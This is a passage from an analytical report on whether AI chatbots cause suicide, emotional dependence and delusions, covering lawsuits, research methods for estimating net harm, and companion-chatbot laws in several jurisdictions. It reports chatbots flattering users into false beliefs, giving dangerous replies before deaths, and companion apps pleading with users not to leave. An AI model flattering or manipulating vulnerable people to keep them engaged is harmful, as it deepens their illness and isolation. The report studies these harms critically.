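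### Foreseeability

A company is negligent only if it owed a duty of care. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that they owed Sewell none because they had no special relationship with him. Florida law generally does not hold people responsible for preventing someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for extending this duty to an app.

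But she found a duty on another basis. In Florida, anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take reasonable precautions if they can control the risk. According to the complaint, Google refused to release an earlier chatbot in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had also warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. To explain the concern, the complaint quotes *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, on people's readiness to find meaning and intent in any text in a language they speak.

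By the year of the EU's first proposal, there was a published warning that people would see meaning and intent in a language model's words. It did not predict suicides or delusions, and a lawyer for the companies could fairly argue that a general worry about misunderstanding is very different from a warning about a teenager's death.

OpenAI would find it hard to deny a general risk after October 2025, when it published its estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning. For earlier harms, plaintiffs need to show what the company knew or should have known at the time. The families in the Canadian case allege that it knew about a specific dangerous user. Since the 1970s, California has required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. But a chatbot company is not a therapist, and a duty to report users could discourage people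 from asking for help.

A finding of foreseeability would not prove that lawmakers ranked chatbots wrongly, because the two standards differ. Conway's test requires a general risk that a company could have reduced, whereas the EU's high-risk list requires a risk at least as great as that posed by systems already on the list.

### When the final act was the user's own

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's negligence and the death. They make exceptions, for instance when the defendant's conduct produced the mental state that led to the suicide, and the families' cases depend on qualifying for one. The families argue that a product that isolates a person and discourages them from seeking help has impaired their ability to make the choice that the company wants to blame for the death.

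Companies answer that the user was already ill. OpenAI, for example, says that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. Prior illness is relevant but isn't a complete defence, because California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and a death can have several such factors. In design-defect cases, courts also often compare a product with a feasible safer version, so a chatbot that merely failed to help could still be defective.

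In tests with simulated users, Nicholls and colleagues gave five models the same delusional transcript, and two became more protective. This suggests that a safer design was possible by late 2025, but not that OpenAI could have built one when it released GPT-4o.

Adams's case is different because she had made no choice. Courts sometimes let bystanders sue over dangerous products, and Florida has done so since 1976. Her estate still has to show that ChatGPT helped cause the killing, which was never discussed in the conversations between ChatGPT and her son made public so far.

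Juries in civil cases decide whether something is more likely than not. In cases about drugs and chemicals, some American courts have therefore looked for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk. If exposed people have r times the usual risk, and the exposure really causes the difference, the share of their cases due to exposure is:

(r − 1) ÷ r

If r is 1.5, exposure accounts for a third of the cases, so any one of them probably had another cause. If r is 3, it accounts for two-thirds. Nobody has a reliable value of r for chatbots and suicide or psychosis. The formula also counts only additional cases, so it would miss an illness that a chatbot made worse. A chat log can partly make up for the lack of a reliable r, especially if it shows the chatbot supplying a method or advising against treatment.

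### What lawsuits can add to the evidence

Litigation can produce evidence that researchers cannot get. In discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The plaintiffs in California expect terabytes of data. Internal test results, user complaints and emails about launch dates would show what OpenAI knew and which safer designs it rejected. Complete chat logs would let experts check the excerpts each side chose, as in the dispute over how often ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help. State cases can also use company records. For example, the attorneys general's notice about Character.AI cites figures on American accounts that Kentucky's complaint took from the company's records.

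Much of this material may never become public. Courts can seal private conversations and trade secrets, and cases often settle before trial. Garcia's case settled before any jury could weigh the evidence about Sewell's use of the app. A family has every right to choose money and privacy over years in court, but researchers and regulators may lose access to the records.

Complaints are much weaker evidence than the documents they are based on. Lawyers write them to win, and may leave out anything that helps the other side. The motion to coordinate the California cases states without qualification that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", but the Vanderbilt researchers thought this might have happened to a previously healthy person in only 3 of their 28 cases. The company's replies need the same caution, since its lawyers also choose what to quote.

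Early rulings can also attract more suits. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that *Garcia* would lead to more suits and warned that wins at this stage might give plaintiffs "false hope". A trial would test the claims properly because each side could cross-examine the other's experts and a judge could exclude experts with unreliable methods.

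Even then, a jury would decide only one person's case. It might find OpenAI liable because ChatGPT lacked a warning, without deciding whether sycophancy causes delusions, or find for OpenAI because one teenager's history was too complicated to establish cause. Neither verdict would show how many other ChatGPT users had been harmed. Documents made public at trial could be more useful for estimating that number.

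## Combining the evidence into a measure of harm

Comparing the evidence for each harm separately shows where the findings are consistent, but a verdict about one death cannot simply be added to a survey of loneliness or a score on a safety test.

| Kind of evidence | Self-harm | Emotional dependence | Delusion reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual cases | Families report dangerous replies before deaths; companies dispute some accounts | Families describe withdrawal from friends and activities | Transcripts prove that it happens, usually alongside other causes of illness |
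| Hospital and company records | Many users show signs of suicidal planning; no comparison with non-users | A small share of users show strong attachment | Clinicians' notes describe worsening illness more often than new illness |
| Surveys | Some users credit chatbots with easing suicidal thoughts | People who use chatbots for company report lower wellbeing | People at higher risk of psychosis use chatbots more for support |
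| Experiments | No trial is large enough | Warmth increases attachment, with no detectable change in average mental health after a month | Flattery makes people surer they are right in a quarrel; no trial has tested delusions |
| Tests with simulated users | Newer models mostly reply more safely | Several companion apps press users to stay | Models differ widely |
| Court proceedings | No finding that a chatbot caused a death | Allegations only | Allegations only |

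The evidence on delusions is most consistent about what chatbots write. Case reports, chat logs and tests all contain replies from GPT-4o that endorse false beliefs, and some later models write far fewer such replies. The evidence conflicts on whether chatbots make healthy people ill, as plaintiffs claim in some lawsuits, or mostly worsen existing illness, as the hospital records suggest.

Part of this conflict may come from who describes the case. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Of the people who wrote about themselves, 55 percent mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis from before the episode, compared with 9 percent of the relatives, partners and friends who sent reports, whose form had no question about diagnoses. Someone who read only the second group's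 reports would conclude that chatbots mainly harm healthy people. The raters also agreed poorly on whether a report described a new mental illness (0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

On dependence, surveys link companionship use to lower wellbeing, while month-long trials found no effect on average mental health. Both results could be right if unhappy people seek out companion chatbots, or if the harm falls on a few heavy users and doesn't show up in an average. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* summarises a study that questioned 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression, which supports the first explanation. However, the review also cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found that loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other.

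Self-harm is the most serious of the three harms and has the least informative evidence. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems. Those who had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more replies that could facilitate harm, and more reliance on chatbots. But they had probably also given chatbots more chances to produce such replies, since a person who never mentions suicide is unlikely to get a dangerous reply about it.

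### How much of the literature is theory

The scoping review, published in August 2026, found 119 articles on how chatbots might harm mental health.

| Topic | Articles | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | All conceptual |
| Chatbots as mental health support | 29 | 18 tested chatbots' replies, mostly to invented prompts |
| Reliance on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Mostly correlational studies and interviews, with three experiments |
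| Emotional dependence and problematic use | 36 | 19 correlational studies at a single point in time; one experiment |
| AI psychosis | 7 | Six conceptual, one test of chatbots' replies |

At least 40 of the 119 articles are theory or commentary, including two conceptual articles on dependence. About 20 more tested chatbots' replies, so roughly half of the literature did not measure what happened to users. A worry can also look better established than it is because many articles repeat it. For example, nine of the 32 general articles mention emotional dependence, but none of the nine measured it.

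The best causal evidence concerns a different problem: people perform worse on some mental tasks after handing similar ones to a chatbot. The reviewers call the research on AI psychosis "largely speculative and basic".

That judgement is now somewhat out of date, because the reviewers finished searching in early November 2025, before the Vanderbilt study and the detailed analyses of chat logs came out. They also left out research focused on benefits, so they acknowledge that their review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

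### Excess harm and net harm

The quantity that matters most is the difference that chatbots make:

Net harm = harmful outcomes among users − harmful outcomes the same people would have had without the chatbot

When chatbots cause more harm than they prevent, epidemiologists call the difference excess harm. For any one person, researchers can observe only the harms caused, so they have to use data from other people or other times to estimate the harms prevented. They also have to specify what "without the chatbot" means, because someone who loses access to ChatGPT might call a friend, open Gemini or talk to nobody.

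OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning belongs to the first term. Platformer set it beside the 12.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 25 who seriously considered suicide during 2024. This is useful context, but subtracting one number from the other would be meaningless because one covers a week and the other a year, and they describe different populations and signs of risk.

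The harms chatbots prevent are at least as hard to count as the harms they cause. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) describes testimonials from people who believe ChatGPT kept them alive, including one who had lost a partner to suicide and wrote, "It saved my life."

A chatbot's net effect on suicide attempts depends on how many it prevents as well as how many it causes. Suppose that 10,000 people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts in a year, and that 400 of them would have attempted suicide without it. The chatbot causes 30 attempts by people who would not otherwise have made one, but it also talks some of the 400 out of an attempt.

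| | It prevents 5% of the 400 attempts | It prevents 10% of the 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts without the chatbot | 400 | 400 |
| Attempts prevented | 20 | 40 |
| Attempts caused | 30 | 30 |
| Attempts with the chatbot | 410 | 390 |
| Net effect | 10 more attempts | 10 fewer attempts |

Changing one assumption by five percentage points turns net harm into net benefit. In either case, the 30 people whose attempts the chatbot caused, and their families, would have the same transcripts and the same grounds to sue. News coverage and lawsuits could therefore be the same whether the chatbot led to more deaths or fewer. Counting all the attempts would not show which was true either, because a yearly total of 400 would typically vary by about 20 through chance alone.

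A net benefit would not excuse the 30 attempts. If another design could avoid 25 of them and still prevent as many as before, the company should adopt it whether or not the current design has a net benefit. But some features may both cause and prevent attempts. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) point out in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* that the benefits and harms of human-like design presumably grow together, so making a chatbot colder might also make it less able to help.

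The calculation also covers only one outcome. A regulator who wanted a single total would have to judge how much relief from loneliness could offset a suicide, and that judgment cannot be derived from data.

### Following users over time

The most direct way to estimate the missing numbers is to recruit people before anything goes wrong, collect their chat logs with consent, and link the logs to health records for several years. Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies that include chat logs. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* also supports following people continuously, because users seem to drift into delusion or crisis over days or weeks, sometimes after losing sleep and withdrawing from others.

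The nearest existing study, *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), linked 187,093 conversations from 766 people to their answers to a standard depression questionnaire. Mental health came up in 5.7 percent of conversations among people with at least moderate symptoms and 3.1 percent among the rest. ChatGPT directed the two groups to professional help at almost the same rate.

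Participants answered the questionnaire only once, and it covered the previous two weeks, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT affected their symptoms. The study also suggests that logs can't replace health records. The best model for predicting at least moderate symptoms from a person's language scored 0.591, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About two-thirds of the people it flagged did not have symptoms that severe.

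Consent makes such studies slow and selective. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 767 of 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users, or 27 percent, completed a study and donated their history. People in a paranoid episode may be even less willing to take part. A study of suicide or psychosis would also need hundreds of thousands of participants, plus a comparison group of similar people who rarely use chatbots. A smaller study could measure sleep, social contact and depression, which change often enough for it to detect.

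### Comparing people before and after a change

Companies regularly alter or withdraw chatbots for reasons unrelated to any one user's health. If researchers have a comparison group, they can calculate:

Effect = (change among users) − (change among comparable non-users)

Comparing the change among chatbot users with the change in a control group removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as exam season. The comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without chatbot use. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applies this method to social media users, after checking that AI companion users and the control groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

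In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified 30 cases in which a company shut down, restricted or altered a chatbot that people used for companionship. For 19 of them, they compared posts on the relevant Reddit forums before and after the change, using unrelated forums to adjust for wider trends. At the start of an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5 percent, though the range of plausible values included no change. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations.

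Safety or compliance was among the reasons for half of the 30 disruptions, so a regulator can't assume that removing a risky feature is harmless. But the average probably overstates the effect of ordinary changes. Do and colleagues included a change only if there was documented evidence that users had reacted badly, except where users lost access altogether. They also measured what people posted rather than what happened to them, and the people who post after a shutdown may not be the same people who posted before it.

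App reviews have a similar weakness. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares reviews of Character.AI across versions of the app without following individual users, so a drop in ratings might only mean that angrier people were writing reviews.

Better before-and-after studies would be fairly cheap if companies published the exact dates of model changes and released some of them region by region. Researchers could then compare emergency visits in regions that had the new model with visits in regions that did not yet have it. This comparison would detect only fairly large effects, because most patients in either region would not be heavy users. The effects of withdrawing a model are harder to interpret, because they combine the shock of losing a companion with any benefit of no longer using it.

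### Reporting serious events

Under Britain's Yellow Card scheme, patients and clinicians report suspected side effects of medicines to the regulator. Dohnány and colleagues propose a similar platform for chatbots, open to users, teachers and therapists. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting the Yellow Card scheme itself and argues that regulators should make monitoring mandatory.

Reports can reveal a new problem quickly, which is why Morrin and colleagues describe their analysis as signal detection. In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released its most flattering update and expanded ChatGPT's memory. However, the form opened in August 2025, and people filling it in would naturally describe recent events. The pattern is a good reason to investigate the update, but it doesn't show that the update caused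 the harm.

Drug reporting is also weakest for the kind of harm at issue here. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* concludes that American reporting systems systematically miss psychiatric side effects that are subjective, delayed, stigmatised or hard to separate from the illness being treated. A reporting scheme for chatbots would probably catch hospital admissions but miss people who slowly stopped seeing their friends. Running it would cost relatively little, but following up the reports would take clinicians' time.

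### Auditing companies' detectors

OpenAI already scans conversations for signs of suicidal planning, psychosis and emotional attachment to the chatbot. Georgetown Law (2025) criticises the company for not describing its method in detail or committing to regular updates. An outside auditor could estimate the error rates of these scans and check that any fall in the number of flagged conversations is due to users being safer and not to a change in definition.

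Finding the cases that the detector misses would take the most work. If there were one among every 10,000 unflagged users, auditors would have to read the conversations of about 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged users to find one missed case. They could save time by sampling more heavily from conversations that the detector almost flagged, then correcting for this in their estimate. Moore and colleagues want companies to share such borderline cases because they may contain early warning signs.

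### Asking patients and investigating deaths

The easiest improvement is for clinicians to ask every psychiatric patient about chatbots, as Bergson and colleagues recommend. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest asking what the patient uses a chatbot for, how far they trust it, and whether they use it more when sleepless, intoxicated or stressed, and reading excerpts of the conversations together. This would take a few minutes per appointment, but some patients would conceal their use.

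Routine questions would also make a much smaller study possible. Researchers could ask people with a first episode of psychosis, and similar people without one, how they had used chatbots before any symptoms began. Because such a study starts with people who are already ill, it doesn't need to follow a million users and wait for some to become ill. Its weakness is that people may misremember their chatbot use, so dated chat logs would help.

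Coroners and medical examiners could ask the same questions after a suicide and, with legal authority, check the person's devices. They would also need a comparison, because about half of Americans use chatbots, and finding one on half of the phones they examined would be little evidence of harm by itself. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that psychiatrists often fail to foresee their own patients' suicides, so outsiders should be wary of blaming a chatbot for any one death. This warning is fair for single cases but is a weaker objection to comparing groups, which doesn't require predicting who will die.

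### Who should hold the data

Companies have the conversations and hospitals have the diagnoses, so neither can measure net harm alone. Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymised data with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. An independent health-data body seems better suited to hold the data than the company, which has a stake in the result, or the regulator, which might fine the company. Researchers could analyse the data on that body's systems and take away only totals.

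The privacy objection is serious. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that long chat histories may still identify people after researchers have removed names and other identifiers. Monitoring could also drive away the people it is meant to protect. The respondents in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* most often turned to AI because they feared the consequences of disclosure, not because they couldn't get care. Some might stop confiding at all if they thought a government office was reading their chats.

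Specific consent answers part of this objection. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research*, the follow-up form stated that researchers might connect participants' answers to "prior research records" but did not name their ChatGPT histories. An ethics board approved this, but linking intimate conversations to hospital records would need plainer wording. Participants should also be able to withdraw, and the law should bar insurers and employers from getting the data, and the police from getting it without a court order.

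Some arrangements expose less private information. The Human Line Project removed identifying details before it gave its reports to Morrin and colleagues. They received no contact information and have not published the original text. *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests secure conversation logs that investigators could consult after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Keeping everyone's conversations for this purpose would be excessive, especially those that users had chosen to delete. A narrower rule could require a company to preserve a log once someone reports a death or serious injury.

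### Why incident counts cannot set a risk tier

A count of incidents can rise because chatbots become more dangerous, more people use them, or journalists write about them more. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate these causes for conversations about suicide and self-harm in the United States. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the OECD's news-based monitor. Removing duplicates and general stories left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

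They then estimated the totals from OpenAI's figures and other public data. By this estimate, conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, though their share of the total fell from 60 to 33 percent.

The totals are doubtful because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's results to every chatbot, and those results came from deliberately difficult conversations. Failure rates in ordinary conversations were probably much lower. The direction of the trend is more credible, because an error that stays the same each year largely cancels out when years are compared. Even so, their model gave only a 59 percent chance that use was growing while harm per conversation fell.

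The choice of measure can also change which product looks most dangerous. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot with 1.2 billion users has 100 confirmed serious incidents in a year, and a companion app with 10 million users has 10. The companion app has a tenth as many incidents, but twelve times as many per user. A regulator that looked only at the number of incidents, as the European Commission largely had to in its 2026 review, could put the stricter duties on the wrong product.

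A rate alone would not determine the risk tier either, because the regulator would also need to know how severe the incidents were, how many would have happened without the chatbot, and how the rate compared with the rates for uses already on the high-risk list.

Getting those answers could take years. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. But the number of users doesn't require a long study, because companies already have it. They could report it every month by product, age group and hours of use without disclosing any conversations.

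## Rules written for chatbots, and the choices that remain

American states are passing chatbot laws without those figures. In 2026, legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot-specific bills, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By September 1, twelve states had companion chatbot laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Unlike the EU's risk tiers, these laws set rules for the conversation itself, such as what a chatbot must do when someone mentions suicide.

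### The first two laws

New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, applies to any "AI companion", a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship", according to the copy in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). Such a system remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes anything "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Replika easily fits the definition, but OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT doesn't.

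The company must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell every user, including adults, that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and at least every three hours after that. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, state assembly member Alex Bores says that people know they are talking to an AI but start treating it as human, and he expects the reminder to interrupt their growing attachment.

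California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) followed, taking effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Because this definition depends on what the chatbot can do, a company can sell one for spreadsheets and still come under the law. The exception for productivity tools covers only bots that people use for nothing else.

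SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, which is close to the EU's transparency duty. It also requires a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services. Every three hours, the company must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York left enforcement of its law to the attorney general.

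From July 2027, companies must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. Like other incident counts, that number could rise for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a more sensitive detector, and it won't show whether anyone called the hotline.

### Rules on design

California's second law, signed on September 10, 2026, goes much further, but mainly for children. A company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Companies that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and submit to independent audits.

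*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) addresses several mechanisms that researchers have studied. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, or discouraging breaks. By default, memory of earlier conversations and push notifications are off, sessions are limited to one hour, and daily use is limited to two. Only a parent can change these settings.

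The ban on discouraging breaks should cover a companion chatbot that pleads with a child not to leave. It less clearly covers one that hints there is one more thing to say, the tactic that kept adults talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

The risk assessment is also weak because it covers severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child", while the hospital records and many of the case reports involve people who were already unwell. A company could conclude that an ordinary 15-year-old would be fine and give too little attention to one who is depressed.

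The new law may also leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's protections for known minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, but most of their replacements don't start until July 1. Until then, it's possible that neither law will require companies to remind children to take breaks.

New York also passed a second law on October 28, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, which includes practically every chatbot. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that companies may not offer to minors. They include flattery, "personal opinions", any suggestion of a personal relationship, and encouragement to keep secrets. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

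One of the twelve is using information about a minor's health or personal life from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before. The rule would limit the intimate profile a companion can build. Read literally, though, it could also stop a chatbot from considering that a girl had mentioned suicide the night before. California's law avoids this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety.

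Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, finds parts of New York's law too vague. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), she asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A tutoring chatbot that praises a correct answer should be allowed under both New York's and California's laws, but California's wording makes this clearer because it bans only excessive praise that is disproportionate to the context.

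### Other states, and who escapes

Of the other ten state laws, Hawaii's is already in force and nine start in 2027. Four of these laws show how much the triggers vary. The details come from Tobey and colleagues and from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

| State | What triggers the duties | Unusual requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | The chatbot's ability to sustain a human-like relationship | Notices every three hours for adults and every hour for minors; limits on excessive praise and on promoting isolation among minors |
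| Oregon | The chatbot's behaviour, such as starting emotional conversations | "Additional intervention", based on clinical practice, if a user stays suicidal after a referral |
| Colorado | Any public service that simulates human conversation | Reasonable methods to estimate every user's age |
| Connecticut | The same broad function, but the main ban covers minors | No companion for minors if it is foreseeably "capable of" listed harmful interactions |

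Other laws restrict how a chatbot can be presented. California's AB 489, for example, bars companies from implying that AI output comes from a licensed health professional, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. Compliance with this kind of rule is comparatively easy to check, since an investigator can ask a chatbot whether it is a therapist.

A law can apply to far fewer chatbots than its definition covers. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes the definitions in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as the broadest. But NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that the technology industry helped write many state bills, and that some of those enacted in 2026 exempt most of the most popular chatbots.

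Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* identifies an exception for web applications that could exempt Google and Meta. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026), some bills also leave out "embedded features", which would matter to any company that builds a chatbot into a larger product. The same document describes a Utah bill that would have covered only chatbots with at least a million monthly users. A threshold like that exempts start-ups, but it would also exempt a small app whose users are unusually attached to it.

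### Federal action and the threat to state laws

Congress has considered several bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's list in the spring of 2026 included the GUARD Act, the CHAT Act and the SAFE Bots Act. As introduced, the GUARD Act would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. In late October, ABC News reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's maker and Google's parent company. The inquiry is useful because the FTC can demand internal records, but it imposes no design rules. The FTC can separately sue companies for unfair or deceptive conduct, whether they call their product a companion or an assistant.

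In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal for a national law that would override many of them. The order can't repeal state laws by itself, and it excluded child safety laws from the proposed override. If Congress followed that outline, New York's ban on flattering children would probably survive, but its reminders for adults might not.

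### Rules in other countries

In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes that cover companion chatbots, with duties starting in March 2026. A service that could show children sexual material, or material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, has to keep it from them, in many cases by checking ages. These codes should help with the most explicit failures, but a chatbot can make a teenager dependent without producing any of this material.

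In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules that dealt more directly with dependence. The draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. It would have required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, step in when these became extreme, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human would have had to take over the conversation.

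Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services where users see content from other users. It covers a site where people publish chatbot characters for others to use, but a private conversation with a company's own chatbot could fall outside it. In February 2026, the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That could matter in the most serious cases, because encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, but the duties would not cover most flattery and emotional pressure, which are legal.

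Italy used data protection law against Replika, so it didn't have to decide whether the chatbot was high-risk. After its order of February 2023, the Italian authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, according to a study of companion chatbots by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups. The company had failed to identify a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and did too little to verify ages.

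Those are real failings, but correcting them all would not make a companion less clingy. When the researchers tested Replika themselves, they found that it had strong guardrails but still fostered dependency.

### Europe's options

The most direct change would be to put companion apps on the AI Act's high-risk list. Some respondents to the European Commission's 2025 consultation wanted companion chatbots on the list, and DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC want stricter compliance duties for the more immersive companions. In a non-binding resolution of November 2025, the European Parliament instead called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, which would not change the rules for adults.

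If the app that offers "a partner who is always there" were classed as high-risk, the company would have to identify foreseeable risks to health before launch, including those from misuse, and consider the effects on people under 18. It would also have to reduce those risks, test the app against measures set in advance, keep technical records, and register the app in an EU database. After launch, it would have to monitor the app in use. If a user died and the company suspected a causal link, it would have at most ten days to tell the authorities.

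These duties would require the company to record whether people could become dependent on a character that sounds hurt when they say goodbye, and what it had done about that. They would also produce the incident reports that the Commission lacked in its 2026 review. Human oversight is harder to picture, because nobody can watch every conversation and most users would not want anyone to. It might mean trained staff who review flagged chats and can halt a release.

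But companies assess their own compliance for most uses on the high-risk list, and their assessments could omit a test for sycophancy, as OpenAI's review did in April 2025. Technical standards that required tests for sycophancy and dependence over long conversations would matter more than the high-risk label.

Enforcing the existing ban on manipulation would be quicker. DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC argue that the ban's requirement of "significant harm" often excludes psychological harm, and they want the Act to recognise dependency explicitly. They seem to overstate the problem with the text, since the Act's preamble mentions harm to psychological health. Proof is the larger obstacle, so a regulator could start with a companion chatbot whose designers wrote its pleas themselves.

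The Digital Services Act bans deceptive interface design on online platforms and requires the largest platforms to assess risks to mental health and undergo yearly audits. Lawmakers wrote it for services that distribute other people's content. An app where users publish characters fits that description better than an assistant that writes every reply itself.

Consumer law avoids this problem because it covers all commercial practices. DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC consider the current directive on unfair practices outdated and want the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation. Consumer law looks like the best fit for subscription pressure, misleading claims and notifications. Rauh and colleagues recorded all of these by going through the apps' screens, without having to show that anyone had become ill. They also cite a count of 337 active companion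 apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022, so there are many to inspect.

Gennari and Palmieri (2026), in *AI Companions for Mental Health*, favour medical-device law. They argue that regulators should classify a product by what it does, so that a company could not avoid clinical testing by calling its app a friend. They point out that when a human friend is also a therapist, both people usually know when the conversation moves between friendship and therapy, but a chatbot doesn't signal the change.

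Gennari and Palmieri's argument is persuasive for an app that runs something like a course of therapy under a "wellbeing" label. It is harder to apply to ChatGPT, which they also count as a possible companion. Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with health, and OpenAI could respond to device rules by ending every conversation about sadness.

### One man in five places

Suppose Daniel, 46, runs a small plumbing business and uses a general-purpose chatbot for invoices. After his wife leaves, he asks it about custody, then about why she left. By autumn he talks to it for two hours every night. It remembers his children's names, asks how he slept, and agrees that his sister has never understood him. He has never mentioned suicide, but he has stopped returning his sister's calls.

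| Where Daniel lives | Whether the rules cover his chatbot | What they do for him now |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably, because it can meet his social needs | Nothing, unless he mistakes it for a human; an age check from 2027 |
| New York | Doubtful under the first law; yes under the second, from 2027 | Perhaps a daily notice; then an age check |
| Washington | Probably, from 2027 | A notice at the start of each conversation |
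| European Union | Yes, unless it is obvious that he is using AI | At most one notice |
| China, under the 2025 draft | Probably, if the service simulates a personality | A reminder after two hours, and a duty on the company to assess his dependence |

The crisis protocols don't help him because he hasn't typed anything that would trigger them. He also stops an hour before the three-hour reminder is due. Someone who talks for twenty minutes at a time, thirty times a day, might never see the reminder either. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California left unclear what counts as a "continuing" conversation.

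The American rules against flattery and isolation protect only minors. New York's second law would bar Daniel's chatbot from flattering him or bringing up his divorce again on later nights until he proves he is an adult. After that, it could do both. In Washington, it could do both without checking his age. Yet many of the best-documented cases of delusion involve adults.

Putting companion apps on Europe's high-risk list would not cover Daniel's chatbot either, because its intended purpose is general assistance. Lawmakers can define companion chatbots by what they are able to do or by how they are marketed. A definition based on ability, like California's, covers Daniel's chatbot but also includes tutoring and wellness tools, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) notes. A definition based on marketing is clearer but does not cover his chatbot.

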